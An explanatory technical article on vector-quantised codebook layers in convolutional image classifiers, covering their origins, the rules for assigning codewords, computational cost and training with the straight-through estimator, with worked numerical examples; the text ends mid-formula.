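# Vector-quantised codebook layers in convolutional image classifiers

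## What does a codebook layer do inside a convolutional classifier?

A codebook layer in a neural network replaces each vector it receives with one from a limited, learned list called the codebook, whose members are called codewords. This operation, vector quantisation, comes from signal compression, where it saves storage and bandwidth. In image classifiers, researchers instead use it so that the network's internal state at each place in an image becomes one of a few hundred codewords, which a person can number and examine.

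Most tools for explaining image classifiers produce heat maps, which mark the regions that mattered for a decision. In *Vector Quantization to Visualize the Detection Process*, Suzuki, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2021) argue that these maps show where a classifier found its evidence but not what that evidence was. If a map highlights a dog's ears, the viewer cannot tell whether their shape, texture or colour mattered. Suzuki and colleagues put a codebook layer into a small image classifier as a first step towards solving this problem. Their network is the running example below.

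### From image to class scores

A colour image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A filter that covers 3×3 pixels and three colours has 27 weights. It produces one number per position, which is high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle.

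A convolutional layer applies many filters in parallel. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and the stacked channels make up the layer's feature map. The next convolutional layer takes this feature map as input, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns that the previous layer detected. Between convolutions, the network applies a non-linear function, commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, the stacked convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

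Deeper layers usually have a coarser grid and more channels. Suzuki and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet-28-2, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network's feature map goes from 32×32 positions with 32 channels to 16×16 with 64, and then to 8×8 with 128. Each of the final 64 positions corresponds to a 4×4 block of pixels, but its values depend on a wider area because the convolutions take in neighbouring positions.

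A codebook layer works on activation vectors, which are easily confused with single activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a feature map as a cube, with image positions along two axes and channels along the third. It uses "activation" for a single cell, the strength of one channel's response at one position. The activation vector is a whole column, which in the running example means all 128 channel values at one of the 64 positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) prefers columns to cells, arguing that networks rarely use single neurons in isolation and that common combinations are more informative than the separate neurons, much as words tell a reader more about English than the 26 letters do.

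Everything up to this final feature map is the backbone. What remains is the head, which turns the feature map into class scores. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, a recent design for interpretable classifiers, write the division as

$$f(x) = h(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is the backbone, $h$ the head and $x$ the image. The typical head has two parts. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over all positions, which reduces the 8×8×128 feature map to 128 numbers and throws away the information about where in the image each response occurred. A linear layer then computes one score per class:

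$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_{m=1}^{128} w_{c,m}\,\bar z_m .$$

Here $\bar z_m$ is the mean of channel $m$, $w_{c,m}$ is the weight that links channel $m$ to class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $\ell_c$ is the score, or logit, of class $c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. For ten classes and 128 channels, the linear layer has 1,280 weights and ten constants.

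### One image through the layer

Suzuki and colleagues place the codebook layer near the end of the network, just before average pooling. Their codebook has 256 codewords. Each codeword is a list of 128 numbers, the same length as an activation vector, so the layer can measure the distance between them. The codebook holds 32,768 numbers in total, and after training it is the same for every image.

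Suppose the backbone turns a photograph of a horse into an 8×8×128 feature map. The layer takes the activation vector at row 3, column 5, computes its distance to all 256 codewords, and records the number of the closest one, 41. It repeats this at the other 63 positions, computing 16,384 distances in all. The result is an 8×8 grid of whole numbers from 1 to 256, called the index map.

The layer then looks each number up in the codebook and writes the corresponding codeword into the grid. Row 3, column 5 now holds the 128 values of codeword 41 in place of the vector that the backbone computed. The result has the shape of the original feature map, 8×8×128, so the pooling and the linear layer need no redesign. In the notation of *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026), slightly simplified, the two steps are

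$$r_{ij} = \arg\min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert z_{ij} - e_k \rVert^2, \qquad q_{ij} = e_{r_{ij}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation vector at row $i$ and column $j$, $e_k$ is codeword number $k$, $r_{ij}$ is the entry in the index map and $q_{ij}$ is the vector that goes on to the head. Some designs measure closeness differently, but the pattern of choosing a number and then looking it up stays the same.

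The layer uses hard assignment, replacing each activation vector with exactly one codeword, even when another codeword is almost as close. The difference between the vector and its codeword is the quantisation error, and any information in that difference is lost to the rest of the network. If two positions are both assigned codeword 41, later layers receive the same vector at both, even if the original vectors differed in ways that could have affected the prediction.

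The codebook layer greatly reduces the information that reaches the head. The original feature map contains 8,192 numbers, which take 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. The index map contains 64 indices, each of which takes 8 bits to identify one of 256 codewords, for a total of 64 × 8 = 512 bits. Anyone who has the codebook can rebuild the head's entire input from those 512 bits, so the prediction cannot depend on anything about the image that they leave out.

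In a network with a codebook layer, the head receives only the codewords, whereas some other methods quantise a copy of the activations separately. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (2023), for example, also turns a classifier's feature map into a grid of codeword numbers and looks the codewords up again, but it keeps a separate set of codewords for each class and uses the set for the class that the classifier has predicted. The quantised version is therefore computed after the prediction and helps to explain it.

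Depending on the paper, a codeword may be called a code, a code vector, an embedding, a prototype or a concept. The codebook is sometimes called a dictionary, and the index map a token map.

### Origins

Vector quantisation began as a way to send signals in fewer bits. The sender and receiver hold the same codebook; the sender transmits only the index of the nearest codeword, and the receiver looks it up. In 1980 Yoseph Linde, Andrés Buzo and Robert Gray published what became a standard method for building the codebook from training vectors. Their algorithm repeatedly assigns each training vector to its closest codeword, then moves each codeword to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. This loop is essentially k-means clustering. When the error has almost stopped falling, the algorithm splits every codeword into two slightly different copies and starts the loop again. Each split doubles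 the size of the codebook, so eight splits turn one codeword into 256.

Image recognition researchers adopted the method in the early 2000s, before deep learning took over the field. In the "bag of visual words" approach, a program picked out small patches of an image and used a hand-designed formula to compute a vector describing each patch. The best-known formula, SIFT, gave vectors of 128 numbers. K-means clustering of many such vectors produced the codebook. The program then counted how often each codeword occurred in an image and passed the counts to an ordinary classifier, such as a support vector machine. The counts ignored where the patches lay in relation to one another, which was a well-known weakness. In the basic version, the formula and the codebook were also fixed before the classifier was trained, so the classifier's errors could not be used to improve either of them.

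Putting the codebook inside a neural network could remove that separation, but networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the final error, and picking the nearest codeword has no useful gradient. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which made a simple workaround popular. Its encoder network turns an image into a feature map, the codebook replaces the map's vectors with codewords, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. The workaround is to pass the gradient back during training as if the codebook step were not there. As in the older compression method, the codewords move towards the vectors assigned to them, by what *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes as a K-means-like algorithm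 that runs jointly with the rest of the training.

Van den Oord and colleagues credit an earlier image-compression method that also combined vector quantisation with a neural network. It trained an autoencoder without quantisation, then added the codebook and fine-tuned the whole network with a soft assignment (a graded weight on every codeword) that gradually hardened. When van den Oord and colleagues tried to train with that scheme from the start, the decoder always learned to undo the soft assignment, so no real quantisation took place. Their own method, the VQ-VAE, trained successfully from scratch and performed almost as well as a comparable model with continuous vectors. On CIFAR-10 it reached 4.67 bits per dimension (a measure of how well a model accounts for the images, where lower is better), against 4.51 for the continuous model and 5.14 for an earlier discrete method. These figures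 don't measure how well a quantised network classifies images.

### Three uses that are easy to confuse

The same mathematics serves at least three purposes in deep learning, and a paper on "codebooks" may be about any of them.

Engineers can shrink a model file by quantising the network's weights. They group the trained weights into clusters and store a codeword number for each weight or short run of weights. The codebook represents the weights, so the stored numbers are the same for every input image, and the activation vectors remain continuous.

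In image generation, codebooks turn images into discrete tokens that a second network can learn to predict, as a language model predicts words. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) describes the usual VQ-VAE arrangement of encoder, codebook and decoder. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues reduced 128×128 colour images to 32×32 index maps with 512 codewords, cutting the number of bits by a factor of about 42.6. They trained another network on these maps, used it to generate new ones, and decoded those into new images.

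Codewords used for image generation must preserve the information a decoder needs to reconstruct the image, which may not be the information that distinguishes one class from another. *Codebook-Based Adaptive Feature Compression With Semantic Enhancement for Edge-Cloud Systems* (2025) reports that such discrete representations perform worse when used directly for tasks like recognition, and attributes this to quantisation noise. Findings about codewords used for generation may therefore not hold for classifiers.

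This section is about quantising a classifier's activations. The codeword numbers change with every image, as they do in a tokeniser, but the network outputs a class instead of reconstructing the image. Few studies have done this in convolutional classifiers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from elsewhere, particularly from transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) added codebooks throughout transformer language models to make the hidden states easier to understand. Unlike the layer in the running example, theirs can select several codewords at once and pass on their sum.

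### Why a finite list might help

Researchers hope that a finite list of internal states can be catalogued and checked. With 256 codewords, a person can collect the image regions assigned to each codeword and see what they have in common. A continuous space can't be catalogued this way, because a new image can always produce a vector that no earlier image produced.

Carter and colleagues mapped what InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier with continuous activations, had learned. They ran one million images through the network, took one activation vector from each, and averaged similar vectors to get a manageable number of pictures. This atlas covers only the kinds of vector that occurred in the sample. A codebook, by contrast, specifies all the states that a layer can be in, as Stanford AI Lab puts it in an account of the work on transformers. For images, Janusz and colleagues speak of a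 "finite, human-interpretable vocabulary of visual primitives".

The vocabulary is finite by design, but the claim that people can interpret it needs evidence. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means clustering on their activation vectors, which produces something close to a codebook, and judged the resulting images worse and less interpretable than those from their own method. Their judgement was subjective, and it concerned clusters computed after training, in a network trained without a codebook. A network trained with one may organise its activation vectors differently.

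The list is also short only for a single position. An 8×8 index map with 256 codewords can take $256^{64}$ values, roughly $10^{154}$, which is too many to check. Summing codewords makes the list long even for one position. A layer that sums eight different codewords out of 256 has about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible combinations at each position, compared with 256 for a layer with hard assignment.

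## How is a codeword chosen for each activation?

Most codebook layers assign an activation vector to the nearest codeword. Other designs compare directions instead of distances, add several codewords together, or take a weighted average of the whole codebook. These rules can give different results for the same vector and codebook. For example, suppose the activation vector has two channels, $z = (1, 0.9)$, and the codebook holds three codewords, $e_1 = (1, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1)$ and $e_3 = (3, 3)$. The table gives the quantities used by the rules.

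| Quantity | Codeword 1: (1, 0) | Codeword 2: (0, 1) | Codeword 3: (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from $z$ | 0.81 | 1.01 | 8.41 |
| Dot product $z \cdot e$ | 1 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| $z \cdot e - \lVert e \rVert^2/2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | −3.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.743 | 0.669 | 0.999 |
| Softmax weight (10 × cosine) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

### Smallest Euclidean distance

The Euclidean rule, used in the running example, picks the codeword with the smallest squared distance, $\lVert z - e_k \rVert^2$. For codeword 1 this is $(1-1)^2 + (0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, the smallest of the three, so the layer passes on (1, 0). The quantisation error is (0, 0.9), so the layer has discarded everything in the second channel. *Lightweight Road Environment Segmentation using Vector Quantization* (2025) applies the same rule outside classification, to the encoder output of a network that segments road scenes.

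The rule divides the space of possible activation vectors into one region per codeword, called a Voronoi cell, which contains all the vectors closer to that codeword than to any other. The boundary between two cells is flat, halfway between their codewords and perpendicular to the line joining them. In the example, the boundary between the cells of codewords 1 and 2 lies on the line where both channels are equal. Codeword 3 is closer than codeword 1 where $2z_1 + 3z_2$ exceeds 8.5, and all three cells meet at (1.7, 1.7). Flat boundaries make every cell convex, meaning that if two activation vectors have the same codeword, so does every vector on the straight line between them.

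Under this rule, a stronger response can receive a different codeword even when the proportions between channels stay the same. For example, doubling $z$ to (2, 1.8) changes the squared distances to 4.24, 4.64 and 2.44, making codeword 3 the nearest.

### The same rule as a convolution

A network can find the nearest codeword without computing any distances. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert z - e_k \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\, z \cdot e_k + \lVert e_k \rVert^2 .$$

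The term $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is the same for every codeword, so it cannot affect which one wins. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the search for a minimum into a search for a maximum:

$$\arg\min_k \lVert z - e_k \rVert^2 = \arg\max_k \left( z \cdot e_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_k \rVert^2 \right).$$

The scores for the three codewords are $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and $5.7 - 9 = -3.3$. Codeword 1 again has the highest score, and the ranking is the same as by distance.

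A 1×1 convolution computes exactly this score. Each of its filters covers a single position and adds a constant, called the bias, to the result. A codebook layer therefore needs one filter per codeword, with the codeword as its weights and $-\lVert e_k \rVert^2/2$ as its bias. In the network of Suzuki and colleagues, 256 such filters would turn the 8×8×128 feature map into an 8×8×256 map of scores. The argmax at each position, which is the number of the highest-scoring channel, gives the index map.

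*Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) uses the same expansion to connect convolutional networks with an older family of methods that compare data with stored prototypes. An ordinary convolution outputs the dot product between a filter and the part of the input under it. This number has no upper limit, so a given value is hard to interpret. In their alternative, the filter is a prototype and the output is its squared distance from the input under it, so zero means a perfect match. The window can be any size; with a 3×3 window over 128 channels, for example, each prototype would have 1,152 numbers and describe a small neighbourhood. A codebook layer with the Euclidean rule is the 1×1 case, followed by choosing the smallest distance. Saralajew and colleagues call their early trials of hard assignment promising but give no figures for them, and most of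 the paper is theory.

In an ordinary convolution, training can set the bias to any value, whereas here the codeword determines it. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, work out the regions for an arbitrary bias $b_k$. Choosing the highest score is then the same as choosing the smallest value of

$$\lVert z - e_k \rVert^2 - r_k, \qquad r_k = 2b_k + \lVert e_k \rVert^2 .$$

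The regions form a power diagram. They are still convex with flat boundaries, but raising $r_k$ enlarges the region of codeword $k$ and shrinks the neighbouring regions. Setting each codeword's bias to $-\lVert e_k \rVert^2/2$ makes every $r_k$ zero and restores the Voronoi cells.

Without the bias, the score is the plain dot product, which favours long codewords. In the example it selects codeword 3 by 5.7 to 1. If no channel value is negative, as is common after a convolutional layer's non-linear function, it selects codeword 3 for every activation vector except the origin, even for (1, 0), which is identical to codeword 1. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) models activation vectors as clusters of equal spread around the codewords, with the bias expressing how common each cluster is. In that model, removing the bias amounts to assuming, before the layer receives any input,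 that codeword 3 accounts for 99.96% of activation vectors.

Their analysis also covers ordinary units that set negative outputs to zero. If such a unit has weights $w$ and bias $-\lVert w \rVert^2/2$, its output is positive exactly when the input is closer to $w$ than to the origin. The unit therefore selects between two codewords, $w$ and the origin, but it outputs a graded number rather than the selected codeword.

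### Largest cosine similarity

The cosine rule compares directions. It divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \frac{z \cdot e_k}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert e_k \rVert} .$$

The vector $z$ points 42 degrees above the horizontal axis. Codewords 1, 2 and 3 point at 0, 90 and 45 degrees, so codeword 3 has the highest cosine similarity to $z$, at 0.999, and is chosen. It is also by far the most distant codeword, 2.9 units from $z$ compared with 0.9 for codeword 1. Janusz and colleagues use this rule of highest cosine similarity to assign activation vectors when they learn their codebook.

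Each region is now a cone with its tip at the origin. Codeword 3 is assigned to every vector whose direction is between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, whatever its length. The vectors (0.01, 0.009), (1, 0.9) and (100, 90) all receive it, so if the layer passes on the codeword, the head gets (3, 3) in each case. This codeword is about 315 times as long as the shortest of the three vectors and a thirty-second as long as the longest, so the difference between a weak response and a strong one is lost. In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, this can change the prediction, because longer vectors contribute more to the logits.

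The cosine rule is also a 1×1 convolution. The length of $z$ is the same for every codeword, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the layer can take dot products of $z$ with codewords scaled to length one, without a bias. The scores in the example are 1, 0.9 and 1.34. The rule is equivalent to scaling all the vectors to length one and applying the Euclidean rule, since the squared distance between two vectors of length one is two minus twice their cosine.

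A codeword's length does not affect which activation vectors it is chosen for. Tamkin and colleagues found that their codewords often grew longer for this reason, which made training unstable, so they added a loss term that keeps the selected codewords close to the activation vectors.

### The sum of several codewords

The codewords that Tamkin and colleagues add together in their transformers are the $k$ with the highest cosine similarities:

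$$q = \sum_{i \in S} e_i ,$$

where $S$ contains the numbers of the selected codewords. With $k = 2$, the example gives codewords 3 and 1, and the output is (4, 3). Both count in full, although one has a similarity of 0.999 and the other only 0.743. The sum therefore discards how similar each codeword was, as well as the length of $z$.

The rule ranks codewords individually, so the ones it selects may not add up to the best approximation of the activation vector. Codewords 1 and 2 add up to (1, 1), which is 0.1 away from $z$, but the rule selects a pair whose sum is 3.66 away. Training can reduce such mismatches by moving the codewords and adjusting the rest of the network, but the selection step does not prevent them.

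The regions are again cones, but each now belongs to a set of codewords rather than one. In the example with $k = 2$, one boundary lies at 45 degrees. A vector at 44 degrees produces the output (4, 3), and one at 46 degrees produces (3, 4). Codeword 3 belongs to both sets, so crossing the boundary changes only part of the output, whereas with hard assignment it replaces the whole output. In a synthetic task based on a machine with 100 states, Tamkin and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 128, with codebooks of 2,000 to 20,000 codewords.

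### Softmax weights

The weights in soft assignment lie between zero and one and add up to one. Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations*, compute the weights from squared distances and pass on the weighted sum of the codewords:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(-\sigma \lVert z - e_k \rVert^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\sigma \lVert z - e_j \rVert^2)}, \qquad q = \sum_k a_k e_k .$$

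The positive number $\sigma$ controls how strongly the nearest codeword dominates. With $\sigma = 1$, the weights in the example are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.0003, and the output is about (0.55, 0.45). With $\sigma = 10$, the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and practically zero, and the output is about (0.88, 0.12). As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the nearest codeword's weight approaches one, which gives hard assignment. Agustsson and colleagues use this property to harden the assignment during training.

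Near the boundary between two regions, the two nearest codewords have similar weights, and these weights change smoothly as the activation vector crosses the boundary. If only the largest weight is used, the regions are the same Voronoi cells as before.

The expansion into a 1×1 convolution also works for the softmax. *NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2015) presents a network for recognising places in photographs, with filter weights $2\alpha e_k$ and biases $-\alpha \lVert e_k \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ takes the role of $\sigma$. Training then adjusts the filters, biases and codewords independently. This makes the network more flexible, but the codeword with the largest softmax weight may not be the nearest. The layer outputs weighted differences between the activation vectors and the codewords, so it retains information that a codebook layer would discard as quantisation error.

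Other designs put different similarities into the softmax. *VLAD-VSA* (2022), a detector of fake faces, multiplies plain dot products by 3. These methods compute the weights for each activation vector separately. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) instead uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm to compute the weights for a whole batch at once, balancing the use of the codewords.

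Janusz and colleagues apply the softmax to cosines, and their description of its sharpness contains a contradiction. The formula that they print is

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(\alpha \cos(z, e_k))}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha \cos(z, e_j))} .$$

The ratio between two weights is $\exp(\alpha(\cos_1 - \cos_2))$, where $\cos_1$ and $\cos_2$ are the corresponding cosines. When the cosines differ, this ratio moves further from one as $\alpha$ grows, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the softmax sharper. The paper's appendix instead states that smaller values make it sharper, and sets $\alpha$ to 0.1.

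Putting 0.1 into the printed formula gives almost equal weights of 0.331, 0.329 and 0.340 in the three-codeword example. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times any other, and the largest possible weight shrinks as the codebook grows. With 2,000 codewords, the number given by the paper's rule of thumb for 200 bird species, the largest possible weight is about 0.0006, while an equal share would be 0.0005. Such even weights are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a "sharp softmax".

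Dividing the cosines by 0.1 instead, which is the same as multiplying them by 10, gives the weights in the table: 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90. The appendix is therefore consistent with a formula that divides by $\alpha$, and their software probably does this. The printed formula, however, gives sharper weights as $\alpha$ increases.

A multiplier that makes the weighting sharp for three codewords can be much too low for thousands, and even 10 may not be enough. If one codeword has a cosine of 0.9 with the activation vector and the other 1,999 all have cosines of 0.3, a multiplier of 10 gives the best codeword a weight of only 0.17, because the many small weights add up.

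### What soft assignment lets through

Hard assignment passes on only a codeword's number, whereas soft assignment can pass on weights from which the entire activation vector can be recovered. In the example with $\sigma = 1$, the logarithm of the ratio between the weights of codewords 1 and 2 equals the difference between their squared distances, $1.01 - 0.81 = 0.2$, which simplifies to $z_1 - z_2 = 0.1$. The weights of codewords 1 and 3 similarly give $4z_1 + 6z_2 = 9.4$. The only solution to both equations is the original vector, (1, 0.9). Cosine weights don't depend on the vector's length, but with enough codewords they can still determine its exact direction.

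Adding up the weighted codewords does not solve the problem. As long as the codewords do not all lie in one hyperplane, different activation vectors always produce different weighted sums under the distance-based softmax, so later layers can in principle learn to recover the original activation, limited only by numerical precision. This is consistent with what van den Oord and colleagues observed when they tried to train with soft assignment from the start.

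*Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) makes the trade-off explicit. Instead of using a softmax, it searches for non-negative weights that add up to one and minimise

$$\lVert z - \textstyle\sum_k a_k e_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a - h \rVert^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the list of weights and $h$ is the hard assignment, with a one for the nearest codeword and zeros elsewhere. A large $\lambda$ forces the weights towards hard assignment. As $\lambda$ approaches zero in the example, the weights approach 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The weighted sum is then $(0.46 + 0.54,\ 0.36 + 0.54) = (1, 0.9)$, which reproduces $z$ without any quantisation error.

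Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that a hard choice does not record the confidence of the assignment. In the example, codeword 1 only narrowly beats codeword 2, by 0.81 to 1.01, yet the head receives (1, 0), just as it would for a perfect match. Soft weights of 0.55 and 0.45 preserve this potentially useful information. They also change smoothly with the activation vector, which gives training a usable gradient.

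The same property makes the network harder to explain, because an explanation that names only the codeword with the largest weight leaves out others that the prediction may depend on. Tamkin and colleagues mention a similar concern about ordinary neurons, whose weak activations might "smuggle" information between layers, and regard codewords that are either on or off as easier to study. The concern applies to the method of Janusz and colleagues, which uses hard assignment to learn the codebook but soft weights to make the prediction. The head receives the highest weight that each codeword reaches anywhere in the image. These weights are graded, so the head's input is not subject to the limit of a few hundred bits that applies to an index map.

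### Codebooks restricted by predicted class

A layer can also limit which codewords are available. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, with its separate codewords for each class, restricts the search to $D^{\hat c}$, the part of the codebook that belongs to the predicted class $\hat c$:

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k \in D^{\hat c}} \lVert z - e_k \rVert .$$

In its experiment on ten ImageNet classes, each codebook holds 4,096 codewords, split equally into about 410 per class.

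Suppose codeword 1 in the example belongs to the class "cat" and codewords 2 and 3 belong to "dog". The layer assigns codeword 1 to $z$ if the classifier predicts "cat", but codeword 2 if it predicts "dog", even though codeword 1 is closer. Each class has its own division of the activation space, and the predicted class determines which division applies.

Every codeword number then identifies the predicted class by design. Finding "dog" codewords in images classified as dogs is not evidence that the classifier recognised parts of a dog, because the method allows no other codewords there. Learning vector quantisation, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1988, also gives each codeword a class label, but it finds the nearest codeword among all classes and uses that codeword's label as the prediction.

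### The cost of a larger codebook

The number of multiplications is proportional to the number of codewords, $K$. For the running example, computing the scores takes 64 positions × 256 codewords × 128 channels, or about 2.1 million multiplications per image. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 128 input and 128 output channels on the same grid takes 9.4 million. Above 1,152 codewords, the codebook layer needs more multiplications than the convolution. Janusz and colleagues tested codebooks from 500 to 128,000 codewords, and the largest would take about a billion multiplications on this feature map.

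Memory use depends on how the software computes the distances. In the running example, subtracting every codeword from every activation vector produces 2.1 million differences, while the convolution produces only 16,384 scores, one for each pair of position and codeword. Saralajew and colleagues give this saving as a reason to expand the square, because computing all distances in parallel by direct subtraction requires a separate copy of the input for each prototype.

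Hard assignment and the sum of $k$ codewords use only the highest-scoring codewords, so a search algorithm can skip most of the codebook. Tamkin and colleagues report that their models are much more efficient when they use fast algorithms to find the largest dot products instead of computing every score. A full softmax needs every codeword's score for the sum in its denominator, so it cannot skip any. If the layer also outputs a weighted sum of all the codewords, the number of multiplications doubles.

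## How is the layer trained when choosing a codeword has no gradient?

Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through a network from the loss (a number that measures the network's error). At each layer it multiplies the gradient by the layer's derivative, which describes how a small change in the input would change the output. In a codebook layer, this derivative is useless because it is zero inside a Voronoi cell and does not exist at the boundary. For example, with the codewords (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3) from the previous section, the activation vector $z = (1, 0.9)$ is mapped to (1, 0). Raising the second channel of $z$ to 0.99 leaves the output unchanged, while raising it to 1.01 changes the output to (0, 1).

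Multiplying by zero makes the gradient zero for every layer before the codebook, so the classification error could train the head but not the backbone.

### The straight-through estimator and the three losses

The workaround that the VQ-VAE made popular is called the straight-through estimator. It copies the gradient at the layer's output to its input. In software, the layer outputs

$$z + \mathrm{sg}[q - z],$$

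where $q$ is the selected codeword and sg is the stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but blocks its gradient. In the forward direction, the two copies of $z$ cancel and the head receives $q$. In the backward direction, the bracket counts as a constant, so the gradient passes to $z$ unchanged.

The codeword appears only inside the bracket, so it gets no gradient from the head and needs a loss of its own. With the two terms that van den Oord and colleagues introduced for this purpose, the total loss of a classifier is

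$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - q \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[q] \rVert^2 .$$

The second term is the codebook loss, which moves the codeword towards the activation vector. The third is the commitment loss, which moves the activation vector towards the codeword with a strength set by $\beta$. Both losses measure the same distance and differ only in which vector the stop-gradient holds fixed.

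In a VQ-VAE, the first term of the loss measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input image. A classifier has no decoder, so a classification loss replaces this term. This is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Suzuki and colleagues write the first term as a general task loss, and *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) notes that a codebook layer can go into any differentiable model.

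For the head in the running example, which consists of average pooling and a linear layer, the classification gradient has a simple form. At row $i$ and column $j$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial q_{ij}} = \frac{1}{64} \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c ,$$

where $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Nothing on the right depends on the position. All 64 activation vectors of an image therefore receive the same classification gradient, whichever codewords the layer has assigned to them. The gradient also fades as the network becomes confident in the correct answer, which leaves the commitment loss as the main influence on the activation vectors.

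### One step in numbers

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.25, and the classification gradient at the layer's output is $(0.2, -0.4)$. The layer has assigned codeword (1, 0) to $z = (1, 0.9)$.

The gradient of the codebook loss with respect to the codeword is $2(q - z) = (0, -1.8)$. Subtracting a tenth of it moves the codeword from (1, 0) to (1, 0.18), a fifth of the way to the activation vector.

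The activation vector $z$ receives a gradient of $(0.2, -0.4)$ from the head through the straight-through estimator and $2 \beta (z - q) = (0, 0.45)$ from the commitment loss, for a total of $(0.2, 0.05)$. If training could adjust $z$ directly, it would move $z$ to $(0.98, 0.895)$. In practice, training backpropagates the gradient to update the backbone's weights, which also affects the activation vectors at other positions and in other images.

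In the second channel the two gradients have opposite signs. Raising the channel's value would reduce the classification loss, but the commitment loss pulls the value down towards the codeword, and its gradient is slightly larger. The two gradients cancel when $\beta$ is about 0.22. The loss printed by Suzuki and colleagues has no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The gradients would then sum to $(0.2, 1.4)$, and the commitment loss would dominate.

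Van den Oord and colleagues included the commitment loss because activation vectors can grow without limit if the codewords train more slowly than the encoder. The copied gradient does not change as $z$ moves away from its codeword, so by itself it can keep pushing $z$ in the same direction. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) also warns that training can diverge without the commitment loss.

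The best strength for the commitment loss is less clear for classifiers than for image models. Van den Oord and colleagues found no real difference in results for $\beta$ between 0.1 and 2.0. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative classifier experiments, which used three architectures with 1,024 codewords, trained on ImageNet100, a set of about 100,000 photographs in 100 classes. Its formula weights the two loss terms differently, but its settings correspond to a commitment weight between 0.025 and 0.5, and it reports that performance starts to fall outside this range. It also uses a mean squared error, so its weights are not directly comparable with those of van den Oord and colleagues.

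### Codewords follow density

In the standard scheme, the codewords receive no classification gradient. The codebook loss is lowest when each codeword is the mean of the activation vectors assigned to it, so it places codewords where they reduce the total squared distance most. Dense and widely spread groups of activation vectors get more codewords than small groups, even if the small groups matter more for telling classes apart.

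For example, suppose the activation vectors have one channel and the codebook has three codewords. Of 1,000 activation vectors, 900 come from backgrounds, half with the value 0 and half with the value 2, and this difference is irrelevant to the class. The other 100 come from animals: 50 from cats with the value 10, and 50 from dogs with the value 11. Codewords at 0, 2 and 10.5 give a total squared error of $100 \times 0.5^2 = 25$. Codewords at 1, 10 and 11 give $900 \times 1^2 = 900$. The codebook loss is much lower for the first arrangement, which makes cats and dogs indistinguishable to the head.

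The backbone can compensate because it does receive the classification gradient. Cat and dog images have different labels, so their gradients differ even when they share a codeword, and training can push their activation vectors apart. If the backbone moved them to 7 and 14, a shared codeword at 10.5 would produce an error of 1,225, and giving each animal its own codeword would reduce the codebook loss. The classification loss thus influences the codewords indirectly, by moving the activation vectors. The commitment loss works against this by pulling both groups back towards the shared codeword.

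Tamkin and colleagues also send the task gradient to the chosen codewords. If codeword (1, 0) received $(0.2, -0.4)$ in addition to the gradient of the codebook loss, it would move to (0.98, 0.22) instead of (1, 0.18). They use no commitment loss, and they put a stop-gradient on the activation vector so that the codebook loss moves only codewords. They found this important for preserving the pretrained network's abilities. Their experiments were on transformer language models.

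Huh and colleagues tested a similar change on classifiers. Their layer outputs

$$z + \mathrm{sg}[q - z] + \nu\,(q - \mathrm{sg}[q]).$$

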